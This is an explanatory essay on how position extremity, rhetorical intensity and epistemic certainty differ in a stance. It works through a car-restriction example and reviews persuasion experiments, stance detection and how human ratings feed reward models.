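# Position Extremity, Rhetorical Intensity and Epistemic Certainty as Separate Dimensions of a Stance

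## The three dimensions of a stance, with an example

A stance is the position that a speaker or text takes towards a proposition or policy. Its direction is the side taken, such as for or against keeping private cars out of city centres. People who favour keeping cars out can still differ in position extremity (whether they want a few streets closed or a complete ban), rhetorical intensity (whether they argue calmly or angrily) and epistemic certainty (whether they are sure of their view or half guessing). In everyday English, "strong" can describe all three, as in a strong proposal, strong language and a strong conviction. Researchers who ask people to judge "strong" and "weak" versions of a text therefore need to know which property they have changed.

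### One claim in four versions

Suppose someone asks an AI system the question about cars, and it answers, "Cities should probably close some central streets to cars at weekends." The table compares this baseline answer with three rewrites. Each rewrite changes one property and, as far as English allows, keeps the other two the same. "Cars" means private cars throughout.

| Version | Wording | What differs from the baseline |
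|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Cities should probably close some central streets to cars at weekends." | Nothing |
| More extreme | "Cities should probably ban all private cars from the whole centre." | The policy |
| More intense | "For heaven's sake, cities should probably kick cars out of some central streets at weekends!" | The tone |
| More certain | "There is no doubt that cities should close some central streets to cars at weekends." | The confidence |

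All four versions have the same direction, since all of them favour restrictions on cars.

Position extremity is how far the content of a claim lies from a stated neutral or baseline position. If the baseline is a city where cars may go everywhere at all hours, closing some streets at weekends is a small change and permanently banning cars from the centre is a large one. A town planner could measure the difference in streets, days and vehicles without knowing the speaker's tone. The baseline has to be explicit because in a city that already bans cars from its centre, closing the streets only at weekends would let cars back in for most of the week.

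Rhetorical intensity is how emphatic or emotionally charged the wording is, with the content of the claim held fixed. In the intense version, the same streets close on the same days, and only "for heaven's sake", "kick out" and the exclamation mark are new. The sentence sounds slightly odd because someone that worked up would seldom say "probably". People tend to sound more certain when they speak emphatically or emotionally, so it is easy to change the certainty of a sentence when trying to change only its intensity.

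Epistemic certainty is how confident the speaker is that the claim is right. The certain version replaces "probably" with "there is no doubt that". "Probably" is a hedge, an expression that weakens a statement by softening its content or lowering the speaker's commitment to it. "There is no doubt that" is a booster, an expression that raises the certainty a text conveys. The baseline also contains the hedge "some", which softens the content, because closing some central streets is a smaller policy than closing them all. Removing both hedges from the baseline would therefore make the answer more extreme as well as more certain.

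### Where the definitions come from

Linguists have mostly defined stance through wording. *Styles of stance in English* (Biber, 1989), which extends earlier work by Biber and Finegan, defines it as the expression, through vocabulary and grammar, of "attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment concerning the propositional content of a message". The study counted stance markers in 500 texts, most of them from two collections of written and spoken British English, and sorted the markers into twelve categories. Adverbs, verbs and adjectives of certainty each had a separate category, as did those of doubt, and there were other categories for hedges, emphatics and markers of feeling. Studies that count words have thus long separated certainty from intensity. A statistical grouping of the texts then produced six styles, one of them labelled "Emphatic Expression of Affect". Emphasis and emotion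 occur together often enough to characterise a style, which is some reason to treat them together as rhetorical intensity.

The terms "hedge" and "booster" are part of the linguist Ken Hyland's model of academic writing. *Hopes and Fears* (2026), a study of emotion in Finnish parliamentary speech, summarises this model and a related division between epistemic stance (certainty, doubt and commitment to truth) and attitudinal stance (feelings and value judgments). Biber's *Historical patterns for the grammatical marking of stance* (2004) accordingly puts "undoubtedly" and "certainly" in a different class from "surprisingly" and "hopefully". It also groups "should" and "must" together as modal verbs of necessity and obligation. All four car sentences keep "should" because a switch to "must" could make the demand stricter, the tone heavier or the speaker apparently surer, and readers couldn't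 tell which the writer intended.

These linguistic definitions cover comments on a claim. They leave out position extremity, because how far the claim itself goes is part of what Biber calls the propositional content. Political scientists start with the position instead. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines a stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, and treats sentiment, the positive or negative emotion in the wording, as a separate matter. Its example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", is cheerful in tone but opposed to Trump. Similarly, in the car question, one supporter of a closure might make a delighted remark about a quiet Saturday street and another a furious one about exhaust fumes. Counting happy and angry words would wrongly put them on opposite sides.

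A full description of a stance must include both the position and the manner of taking it. Researchers have not generally agreed on a single usage of the word "stance". *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 28 distinct uses across 19 studies, in fields from sociolinguistics to philosophy.

### Held and expressed certainty

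Bhattacharya and colleagues also distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement, from an attitude, which is a private evaluation. They argue that the two are probably related, but not perfectly. We can similarly distinguish held certainty, which is the speaker's inner state, from expressed certainty, which is what the text conveys. A transport planner with no doubts may write "probably" out of courtesy to colleagues, and a campaigner with private misgivings may write "there is no doubt". The rewrite in the table changes only expressed certainty, since nobody had to become more convinced to produce it.

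The distinction has a technical counterpart in AI systems. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) defines external certainty as the confidence an outside observer perceives in a model's text, regardless of the model's internal confidence scores. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the two agree by having 30 publicly available models answer questions and report their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the researchers compared these reports with the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. Adding cues such as criticism or approval to the prompts raised the reported confidence without bringing it closer to the internal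 figure.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the internal probability is itself an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Their models also reported numbers, which may not behave like "probably" or "no doubt" in prose. Still, a correlation this low is a good reason not to infer what a model "holds" from how it words an answer. People who judge an AI answer normally see only the text, so they respond to the certainty it expresses.

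Research on AI text often measures assertiveness, which usually mixes rhetorical intensity with expressed certainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a typical scoring instruction for a language model judge. It defines assertiveness as how "strongly and confidently" a statement presents its arguments, on a scale from 0.0 for hesitant language to 1.0 for language that leaves no room for doubt. Most of the instruction concerns confidence, but "strongly" can also describe tone, so a judge could reasonably score the "for heaven's sake" sentence higher than the baseline, although both contain the same "probably".

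### Ratings, preference comparisons and reward models

A rater is a person who reads an answer and judges it, and a rating is the score that the rater gives, for example agreement on a five-point scale with the statement "I approve of this AI response". In a preference comparison the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect such judgments to train a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people prefer. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the usual approach gives every answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

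P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices. Developers then adjust a language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

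A language model may learn to produce whatever raters reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this stage of training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A developer who suspects that raters favour "there is no doubt" over "probably" can test this by writing the same answer both ways and collecting ratings.

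Contested political questions give researchers another reason to vary the stance of AI answers. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and companies have been tuning their models against various neutrality tests. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an answer's neutrality by the approval it earns from people on both sides of an issue. The study used GPT 5.4 to generate answers for one side, for the other side and for both, and added the default answers of five AI models. Its 7,434 participants each judged four answers on seven statements, giving 208,152 ratings. Without varying the stance, researchers could not tell how much approval a different answer would have won.

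### Three candidate causes

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how people react to a "strong" answer about cars, and writes this one: "For heaven's sake, there is no doubt that cities should kick all private cars out of the whole centre!" Raters give the baseline an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the strong version 3.1. (The figures are invented.) Raters may object to a total ban, dislike the tone, or distrust anyone who claims to have no doubt about a matter of policy. Any combination of these reactions could explain the drop of 0.7. Raters could even have liked the confidence but disliked the ban more.

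A mixed manipulation is an experimental change that alters two or more dimensions of a stance at once. The result is usable as a finding about the two sentences, but it doesn't show which dimension was responsible, and each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If the ban put people off, stating it more calmly would not help, but if the tone did, the developer could keep the policy and drop "for heaven's sake".

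Discrepancy is the distance between a text's position and the one its reader already holds. The strong answer has a smaller discrepancy than the baseline for someone who already wants every car gone, and a larger one for someone who drives to work in the centre. Making the position more extreme can therefore please one rater and annoy another, while both may find more intense rhetoric tiresome.

Preference comparisons face the same difficulty when the answers come from different models and nobody has matched them. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a pair of answers to a question about who the South African president is. The rejected answer was "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one named Cyril Ramaphosa, opened with "As of my last update", and advised the user to check recent sources because political positions can change. It was therefore longer and more hedged as well as naming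 a different person. The name probably decided the preference, but the label records only which answer was preferred, so a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to give higher scores to caveats as well.

Experimenters can address the problem in two ways. A factorial design varies several factors in combination, so the experimenter can estimate the effect of each separately. With two levels of each dimension, the car answer would need eight versions. A manipulation check measures whether a rewrite changed the intended property and no others. For the "for heaven's sake" sentence, the experimenter could ask a separate group of readers how many streets would close and how sure the writer seems. If they report more closed streets or a surer writer than readers of the baseline do, the rewrite changed more than the tone.

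## Position extremity: how far a claim goes

People call a claim "strong" or "extreme" in at least three senses, which can rank the same two claims in opposite orders. One is the claim's distance from the status quo, which a reader might measure by counting the streets that a proposal would close. Psychologists often measure its distance from the reader's own opinion instead. Logicians compare two claims by asking whether one follows from the other.

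### Three definitions of extremity

The first definition is distance from a scale's neutral point. For the car question, the scale could be the weekly share of "street-hours" closed to private cars, where a street-hour is one central street for one hour. If 0% is neutral, closing a quarter of the streets for the whole weekend comes to about 7% (a quarter of 48 hours out of 168), and a complete ban comes to 100%.

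Discrepancy measures a claim's distance from the reader's own view instead of from the neutral point. For a resident who wants every car gone, the weekend closure is 93 points away and the ban is 0, so the milder proposal is farther away. A resident who wants half the street-hours closed is almost equally far from both, at 43 points from the weekend closure and 50 from the ban.

The remaining definition is logical strength. One claim is stronger than another if the first entails the second, meaning the first cannot be true unless the second is too. "All the closed streets became quieter" entails "some of the closed streets became quieter", and "the closure cut traffic by more than 20%" entails "the closure cut traffic". We can compare claims this way without a neutral point or a reader, but we cannot rank many pairs. For example, "the closure cut traffic" and "the closure hurt shops" are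 both bold claims, but neither entails the other.

A logically stronger claim also need not be further from neutral. "The closure cut traffic by between 1% and 3%" entails "the closure cut traffic", so it is the stronger claim, but it is stronger because it is more precise, and the effect it describes is tiny. Entailment is an even less reliable guide to extremity when the claims are about policies. A complete ban would close the central streets at weekends, but someone who recommends the ban need not recommend a weekend closure on its own, and may think that it would only push the traffic into Monday.

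### Why a stronger claim warrants no more confidence

For factual claims, entailment sets a limit on probability. Let A be the stronger claim and B the weaker claim that A entails. B can be true in two ways, either together with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term is a probability, so it cannot be negative. P(A) is therefore at most P(B), and the two are equal only if there is no chance of B being true without A. The same holds when every probability is conditional on the same evidence.

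Suppose a city has noisy counts of cars before and after a closure, and an analyst gives a probability of 0.15 that traffic did not fall, 0.50 that it fell by up to 20%, and 0.35 that it fell by more than 20%. "The closure cut traffic" then has a probability of 0.85, and "the closure cut traffic by more than 20%" has a probability of 0.35. The analyst can fairly add "probably" to the first claim but not to the second.

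Better evidence can change both probabilities. After a year of automatic counts, the analyst might assign the larger fall a probability of 0.95, higher than the weaker claim's earlier 0.85. The weaker claim's probability must then be at least 0.95.

When someone rewrites an answer to make it more extreme, the evidence may no longer justify the certainty it expresses. For example, adding "by more than 20%" and keeping "probably" expresses the same certainty about a stronger claim. A rater who knows the traffic counts could mark the rewrite down for overclaiming without objecting to large effects as such.

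### The discrepancy experiments

In the 1950s and 1960s psychologists tested whether a message changes people's opinions more when it asks for a bigger change, and their early results conflicted. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reports that Hovland, Harvey and Sherif (1957) found that people moved most towards positions moderately far from their own and little towards positions very near or very far away. Zimbardo (1960) led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and found the most change where the disagreement was greatest.

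Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, looked for an explanation in who the message came from. They used cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort that people try to reduce. Someone who reads a message they disagree with can reduce this discomfort by changing their mind or by thinking less of the author, but it is harder to think less of an eminent author. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes the procedure. Participants rated passages of poetry and then learned of someone else's favourable opinion of passages they had disliked. Some believed the opinion came from T. S. Eliot, and others believed it came from a student at a college with no great reputation.

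The experimenters also varied how far the opinion lay from the participant's own. According to Nemecek, the highly credible source produced more change at a moderate distance than at a small one, and its effect did not drop significantly at a large distance. The less credible source had its greatest effect at a moderate distance and less effect at greater distances.

Bochner and Insko (1966) suspected that even the largest of these distances had been too small to make people doubt an eminent source. Their messages recommended anything from eight hours of sleep a night down to none. For the highly credible source, opinion change rose significantly in a straight line across this range, which they had not predicted. It fell sharply at the most extreme recommendation, but Nemecek notes that the fall did not appear to be statistically significant. Together, the experiments show that opinion change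 need not rise steadily with distance and that a less credible source reaches its limit at a smaller distance, but they don't establish where the decline begins. Holmes (1976), in *The effects of amount of prior information, source expertise, and source discrepancy*, reviewed this research and called its results largely inconsistent.

Nemecek also pointed out that discrepancy is hard to separate from violated expectations. Advice to give up sleep, for example, is far from both what most readers believe and what they expect anyone to recommend. He defined discrepancy as the message position minus the reader's initial attitude, and "disconfirmation" as the message position minus the position the reader expected from that source. Changing the message position therefore alters both. Earlier experiments had found that a message persuades more when it defies expectations, so disconfirmation might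 have caused effects attributed to discrepancy.

To test this, he used two rules at a small college. One required students to attend chapel twice a week, and the other allowed mixed visiting in the dormitories for 11 hours a week. In a pilot, 36 students gave the number they would set for each rule and guessed what eight sources would choose, from the dean of students to a known opponent of organised religion. Nemecek could then pair sources and messages to vary discrepancy while holding disconfirmation constant, and vice versa. He expected the effect of discrepancy to disappear, but it persisted among his 183 participants. Distance from the reader's view therefore seems to matter independently of disconfirmation, at least for students judging rules they lived under.

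Some experimenters have tried to change discrepancy through wording alone. Nemecek describes a study of attitudes to pornography by Wood and Eagly (1981), in which the source called his own feelings either "strong" or "moderate". Wood and Eagly found no effect of discrepancy and suggested that their participants were not involved enough in the topic. Another possible reason is that the two messages differed in intensity or certainty but hardly in position, since a man with strong feelings about pornography may want the same law as a man with moderate ones.

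### Accepting a claim and being changed by it

A person who rates an answer is usually saying how acceptable it is, which is a different thing from how far it moved them. Holmes sets out a model by Fishbein and Ajzen that keeps the two apart. If a source says that something is certain and the reader already agrees, the reader accepts the claim fully and changes nothing. In a version that Ajzen and Sejwacz proposed in 1975, the probability of acceptance falls with discrepancy D, which runs from 0 to 1:

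p = e^(−D/f)

Here f stands for everything that makes acceptance easier, such as an expert source or a reader with little prior information. The change in belief is the distance multiplied by the probability of acceptance:

C = p × D

As D increases, the first factor decreases and the second increases. C peaks at D = f, where its derivative is zero. If f is 0.5, belief change rises until the message is halfway across the scale and then declines. If f is 1 or more, it rises over the whole scale. The table gives values calculated from the two equations.

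| Discrepancy | Acceptance, f = 0.5 | Change, f = 0.5 | Acceptance, f = 1.5 | Change, f = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The columns for f = 0.5 resemble the results for the less credible source in the poetry experiment, and those for f = 1.5 resemble the results for Eliot, the more credible source. In both cases acceptance falls with each increase in the message's distance. With the more credible source, the most distant message is the least acceptable of the three but changes belief the most.

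Ajzen and Sejwacz tested the acceptance equation by asking people to judge opinions on topics such as the chance of life on Jupiter. They attributed the opinions to a NASA scientist, a science fiction writer and a New York bartender. Participants rated how acceptable, reasonable and agreeable each opinion was. Ratings fell as distance increased, and the source's credibility raised them most when the distance was large.

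The equation for change has done less well. Holmes had participants estimate the chances that school leavers would get into a state university, or that French films would be shown in the United States, and then gave them other people's estimates. Discrepancy had the expected effect on the university estimates. For the film estimates, its effect was significantly weaker and the source's expertise made no difference. The ratio of actual change to advocated change was also only a rough guide to acceptance. Because the model's positions are probabilities, a claim near the end of the scale is more certain as well as more extreme.

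### Raters who start from different positions

If approval of an AI answer behaves like acceptance, the acceptance equation can show how sharply raters might disagree. Suppose one group wants no restrictions on cars, another wants a complete ban, and f is 0.5. The first group would accept the weekend closure with a probability of 0.87 and the ban with a probability of 0.14. The second group would accept the closure with a probability of 0.16 and the ban with a probability of 1.00. The groups and the value of f are invented, and Ajzen and Sejwacz tested beliefs about facts, not policies.

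With equal numbers in each group, average acceptance is 0.51 for the closure and 0.57 for the ban. An experimenter who looked only at these averages might conclude that extremity hardly matters, although it strongly affects every rater's acceptance. The averages become 0.73 and 0.31 if four in five raters oppose restrictions, and 0.30 and 0.83 if four in five want the ban. Because the estimated effect of extremity depends on who took part, an experimenter needs to know each rater's own position before interpreting it. Stray and colleagues look for approval on both sides of an issue, which also keeps opposing groups from cancelling out.

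Distance alone may not predict a rating. *A New Look at the Relation Between Discrepancy and Change* describes an experiment that used a computer system to set people's starting beliefs at points next to the middle of the scale. Equal discrepancies did not produce equal agreement with the source, let alone the equal change that existing models predicted. One possible reason is that readers care where a claim lies relative to the neutral point as well as to their own position.

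Two people may also experience the same distance differently. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, call the distance as the reader perceives it psychological discrepancy, and model it as

ψ = kD / P

where D is the distance between the message and the reader's initial position, P is the width of the range of positions the reader has in mind, and k is a constant. A rater who has only ever considered closing up to a fifth of the street-hours has a range of 20 points. For that rater a proposal 10 points away feels five times as distant as it does for someone who has considered everything up to a complete ban.

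An earlier experiment by Fink and colleagues (1983) varied this perception by changing the order of two messages. Beliefs changed more when the moderate message followed the extreme one than when it came first. Similarly, the weekend closure may seem less extreme to a rater who has just read the total ban than to one who reads the closure first.

Huang and colleagues then varied both the position of a message and the width of the range among 448 participants. In the best-supported model, readers give a message less weight when it feels more distant, but their perception of its position doesn't change. All the messages advocated a position at or above the reader's own on the scale, so the finding covers movement in only one direction.

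### Measuring the extremity of a text

Natural units are the easiest to defend. Nemecek chose chapel services and visiting hours because "four services a week" means much the same to everyone, whereas a 4 on a seven-point scale does not. Street-hours have the same advantage, but they ignore other differences between policies, such as whether disabled drivers are exempt and how large the fines are.

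When policies differ in several ways at once, researchers can ask experts to place each one on a scale. Transport planners might use a scale from 0 for "no restrictions on private cars" to 10 for "a permanent ban throughout the centre". They should see each policy in plain words, because angry phrasing could affect their placement. Several experts should place each policy independently, since wide disagreement would mean the scale is unclear or the policy is hard to compare with the others. The experts' own opinions can also distort their placements. Social judgment theory, as Huang and colleagues summarise it, holds that people perceive a very distant message as even further from their own position than it is. A planner who opposes all restrictions might therefore score a large closure too near the ban. Including planners with different views would make such errors easier to spot.

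Experimenters can also ask readers how extreme an answer seems. Fowlie (2020), in *A Subjective Measure of Attitude Extremity*, examined a similar choice in measuring people's own attitudes. For an objective measure, researchers calculate extremity from people's responses to a judgment task, such as how far their rating of genetically modified food lies from the midpoint. For a subjective measure, researchers ask people how extreme they think their attitude is. The subjective measure assumes that people understand "extreme" as the researcher does and have some idea of what counts as very extreme.

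In two studies, Fowlie found that the objective and subjective measures were only modestly correlated. In the first study, they had independent and opposite effects on resistance to persuasion, so swapping one measure for the other could reverse a conclusion. Earlier research on ambivalence, or having both positive and negative evaluations of the same thing, had found similarly modest correlations between objective and subjective measures, from 0.27 to 0.49. Fowlie argues that measurement error cannot explain such low correlations, because each measure was quite reliable.

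Fowlie's results concern what people think of their own attitudes and may not apply to judgments of a text. Even so, how extreme an answer seems is a separate measurement from what it would do, such as close 7% of street-hours. A reader's impression can change with the tone, the source or the reader's own politics while the policy stays the same.

Both kinds of measurement need a neutral point, and the middle of the scale is often a poor choice. A week has 168 hours, so the midpoint for visiting hours at Nemecek's college would have been 84. The rule allowed 11, so a student who proposed 84 would have been asking for more than seven times as many. At a college with unrestricted visiting, the same proposal would halve the hours. The neutral point can also shift with opinion, since a policy that once sounded radical may become ordinary after a few neighbouring cities adopt it. Experimenters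 who compare ratings from several countries or years therefore need a separate baseline for each.

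## Rhetorical intensity: how emphatically a claim is worded

Most communication researchers adopted a definition of intensity that also refers to a neutral point. In 1963 John Waite Bowers defined language intensity as the quality of language that indicates "the degree to which the speaker's attitude toward a concept deviates from neutrality". That deviation is the attitude's extremity, so the definition treats wording as a measure of position. By this standard, "Cities should ban all private cars from the whole centre" is intense even when said flatly, because only someone far from neutral would propose it. "For heaven's sake, cities should close some central streets at weekends!" is also intense, but because of its emphatic wording.

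The definition also assumes that wording follows attitude. Bradac, Bowers and Courtright's 1979 review, *Three Language Variables in Communication Research*, describes an experiment in which people chose less intense words for a hostile audience than for a friendly one. A campaigner who uses milder words to argue for a ban in front of motorists may still want the same ban.

### How experimenters made messages more intense

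Bowers took four persuasive speeches and removed every word he thought showed an attitude towards the topic. Judges rated the intensity of possible replacements, and he filled the blanks with the highest-rated words in one version and the lowest-rated in the other. This changed about 125 terms in each 1,500-word speech. The intense words included "lethal", "fatal" and "devastating". Calling a policy "lethal" signals how the speaker feels, but it also claims that the policy kills people.

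Later experimenters kept the definition but chose quite different words. According to Bradac and colleagues, one team used "very bad", "bad" and "poor" for high, moderate and low intensity. Another researcher put "always" in the intense messages and "sometimes" in the mild ones, which Bradac and colleagues considered closer to a change in probability than in evaluation. It also changes the content, since a street that is always jammed has a worse problem than one that is sometimes jammed.

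Researchers at Michigan State University varied intensity with words from evaluative assertion analysis, a method in which judges rate how firmly a verb or adverb ties a subject to what follows. "Is" ties them firmly, while "might agree with" ties them loosely. Kochevar (1967), in *The Effects of Message Intensity on Evaluations of the Source*, used such words to write two versions of an article against frequent toothbrushing. In the intense version, brushing too often "causes gum infections", while in the mild version it "may occasionally cause" them. The intense version also included "absolutely", "definitely" and "positively".

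Kochevar openly treated intensity as a matter of position. He expected the intense article to persuade more because readers would see it as further from their own beliefs, and he cited the discrepancy experiments of Hovland and Zimbardo in support. His manipulation check did not separate intensity from position either. Readers rated how strongly the author felt about excessive toothbrushing, on a seven-point scale from very strongly opposed to very strongly in favour. Those who read the intense version placed the author nearer the opposed end (1.72 against 2.73), but a more extreme or more certain claim could have produced that difference without any change of tone. Some readers told Kochevar afterwards that the mild version was "weak" because it drew no definite conclusions, which suggests that the two versions differed in more than tone.

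### Emotionality and specificity

Hamilton (1987), in *The Mediated Impact of Language Intensity on Attitude Change*, came closer to separating wording from content. He argued that researchers had used "intensity" to mean both emotionality, which is how much feeling the choice of words reveals, and specificity, which is how precise the words are. Emotionality is close to what we have called rhetorical intensity. Specificity mostly concerns the claim itself, because a more specific word, such as "bloodstream" instead of "body", makes a logically stronger claim.

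He then wrote two versions of an article about selling heroin legally to addicts, changing roughly one word in four. He tried not to alter the article's claims or the size of the consequences it described. The table shows some of his substitutions, with a judgment of what each one changes besides intensity.

| Mild version | Intense version | What changes besides the tone |
|---|---|---|
| "passed away" | "died" | Nothing |
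| "shady" | "sleazy" | Very little |
| "body" | "bloodstream" | Precision |
| "some" | "many" | Amount |
| "large" | "astronomical" | Size |
| "may cause" | "causes" | Certainty |
| "probably" | "definitely" | Certainty |

Hamilton included the certainty words deliberately, because he held that the certainty of a statement helps to determine its specificity. Readers noticed them in a pretest, in which 23 students rated the intense version and 21 the mild one on seven-point scales between pairs of adjectives. The ratings of the two versions differed by 1.15 points on the scale between "intense" and "nonintense" and by 1.11 points on the scale between "confident" and "unsure". Hamilton included both scales in his measure of intensity, so a reader who rated the author as more confident also counted as rating the article as more intense.

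### Which devices leave the claim alone?

One way to test whether a rhetorical device changes the claim itself is to ask whether someone could accept the plain version of a sentence but reject the intense version as false or as bad policy. If a reader could object to the intense version only as rude, overwrought or tiresome, the device has changed little besides the tone.

Exclamation marks and interjections such as "for heaven's sake" generally pass. Swearing does too, so obscenity experiments are some of the cleaner evidence about intensity. Bradac and colleagues concluded from two such experiments that obscenity lowers ratings of a speaker's competence and, at least for men, reduces persuasion. Tone of voice also passes, since an actor can read the same script calmly and then furiously. Bowers used recorded speeches, and Kochevar objected that volume and inflection might have varied along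 with the words. An experimenter could vary intensity alone by keeping the words the same and changing only the delivery.

Charged vocabulary sometimes leaves the claim unchanged. "Kick cars out of" and "close to cars" can describe the same closure. "Cars are poisoning the centre" and "cars are polluting the centre" are harder to treat as equivalent, because a reader might accept that there is pollution and deny that it poisons anyone. Insulting opponents does change the claim. "Only a fool would keep cars in the centre" is about people who disagree as well as about cars. Several of the studies behind the 1979 review used "opinionated" statements, which attack people who disagree, and Hamilton objected that these add a proposition about the audience.

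Intensifying adverbs often change more than a claim's emphasis. "The street is extremely noisy" claims more noise than "the street is noisy", so a sound meter could show the first to be false and the second true. "Absolutely" tends to raise certainty along with emphasis.

Metaphor is the most awkward case because a metaphor rarely has one agreed literal equivalent. "Traffic is strangling the city" might mean that journeys are slow, that shops are losing trade or that the centre will soon be uninhabitable. In 1964, Bowers found that the metaphorical words in his own word lists were almost exactly the ones his judges had rated as intense. Kochevar recounts that two years later, Bowers and Osborn compared speeches that ended with intense metaphors to speeches that ended literally, and the metaphorical endings changed attitudes to the topic more. They may have done so because of their tone or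 because listeners took them to describe something worse.

### Whether intense wording persuades

Intense wording has mostly had very little effect on opinion. Both of Kochevar's articles, one intense and one mild, turned readers against toothbrushing. On a scale from 4 to 60, where higher scores mean more opposition, readers of the intense version averaged 29.72 and readers of the mild version 28.81, compared with 17.19 for people who had read an unrelated article. Only 55 people read the two versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, but larger experiments found much the same. Hamilton recalculated the earlier results as correlations between intensity and attitude change. These were 0.03 and 0.05 for Thompson's two messages, 0.04 for Kochevar's experiment and 0.08 for a replication of it. In Hamilton's own experiment, with 287 participants, the correlation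 was 0.02.

The 1979 review had nevertheless proposed that intense language makes a message more effective when readers already agree with it and less effective when they don't, and that it helps credible speakers and harms less credible ones. Hamilton found neither pattern when he reanalysed the published data. In his experiment, credibility had the predicted effect when the author was a man but not when the author was a woman, and he put this down to sampling error.

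He explained the tiny overall effect as the end of a chain. Intense words make a message seem more intense, an intense message seems clearer and more coherent, a coherent message makes its author seem more competent, and a competent author changes more minds. His statistical model gave each link a strength, and the effect of the whole chain is their product:

0.38 × 0.55 × 0.68 × 0.34 ≈ 0.05

Each of the four links is at least moderate, but their combined effect is almost zero. Only the first link was strictly experimental, because Hamilton could assign people a version of the article but not an impression of it. Some readers may have found the article clearer because they already thought the author competent. The link from intensity to coherence could also have come from how specific the words were, since Hamilton expected precision to matter more for clarity than emotion does.

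A separate path in the model showed the opposite effect. Among readers who thought the author equally competent, those who found the article more intense thought the author less trustworthy. A single overall rating could hide both effects.

Intense wording may also affect how closely people read. In two experiments on linguistic extremity, participants processed a message with extreme wording more than a control message. In the second experiment, which used a different topic, extreme wording also raised people's intentions to sign a petition when the message contained strong arguments, and the extra processing statistically accounted for the increase. If intensity works mainly by drawing attention to the arguments, its effect in an experiment will depend on how strong those arguments are. Kochevar and Hamilton each used a single article, so neither could have detected this dependence.

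### Rewriting arguments with more or less emotion

Experimenters used to choose every substitution by hand, but they can now have a language model rewrite a text and people check the result. Chen and Eger (2025) did this with English and German arguments in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* They took 50 pairs of arguments from each of five collections, three of them drawn from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same topic, but only one was emotional. They then told GPT-4o to make the emotional argument calmer and the calm one more emotional while keeping the meaning of each.

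People compared four pairs of arguments for each topic: the two originals, the calmed version of the emotional argument against the original calm one, the emotional original against the heated version of the calm one, and the two rewrites. For each pair, they said which argument was more convincing and which stirred stronger emotions, with ties allowed. Chen and Eger never paired an argument with its own rewrite because they wanted to keep people from simply applying their beliefs about whether emotion should count.

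Three crowdworkers compared each of 50 rewrites with its original and rated their similarity of content 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences and 5 meant identical content in a different style. The emotion judgments showed that, overall, GPT-4o had raised and lowered the emotional effect as intended. Together, these checks give better evidence than the older experiments had that the content stayed the same, although neither measured how certain the writer seemed.

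The convincingness ranking stayed the same as for the two originals in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. When it changed, whether emotion helped or hurt depended on the material. In the parliamentary collections, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online portal, it helped and hurt about equally often, at roughly 18% each. In a German collection on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest this may be because those topics call for factual evidence.

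Some of these changes must be due to chance, because convincingness is a subjective judgment. All the annotators agreed on no more than 16% of the pairs in any collection. If people judged the same pair twice without any rewriting, some would change their minds, and we would expect about as many changes in one direction as in the other, as in the online portal results. The lopsided results are harder to explain by chance, especially the German 30% against 14%. Tone may also have had an effect where the ranking stayed the same, because an argument can become slightly more convincing without moving ahead of the other one in the pair.

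The experiment also treated emotion as a single quantity. Chen and Eger cite earlier work by Greschner and Klinger in which joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. If one argument were rewritten to express more pride and another to express more anger, both would count as more intense, and the opposite effects on how convincing they are could offset each other.

The researchers put the same comparisons to 11 language models. Most also kept their rankings in more than half of cases, but their individual verdicts matched the human majority little better than random guesses would. A developer who uses a language model as a judge therefore can't assume it will react to a heated answer as a person would.

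### Tone and direction

Computer scientists have collected evidence that tone is a poor guide to which side someone is on. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label more than 4,000 tweets for their stance on one of five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. They also had the same tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral in sentiment, without showing the target. Sentiment helped a computer to predict stance but was not sufficient by itself.

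Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, compared the stance and sentiment labels of 4,063 of the tweets. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target were positive in tone. Among the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive although 63% opposed atheism. Among those about climate change, half were negative although 59% agreed that it was a real concern. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.12.

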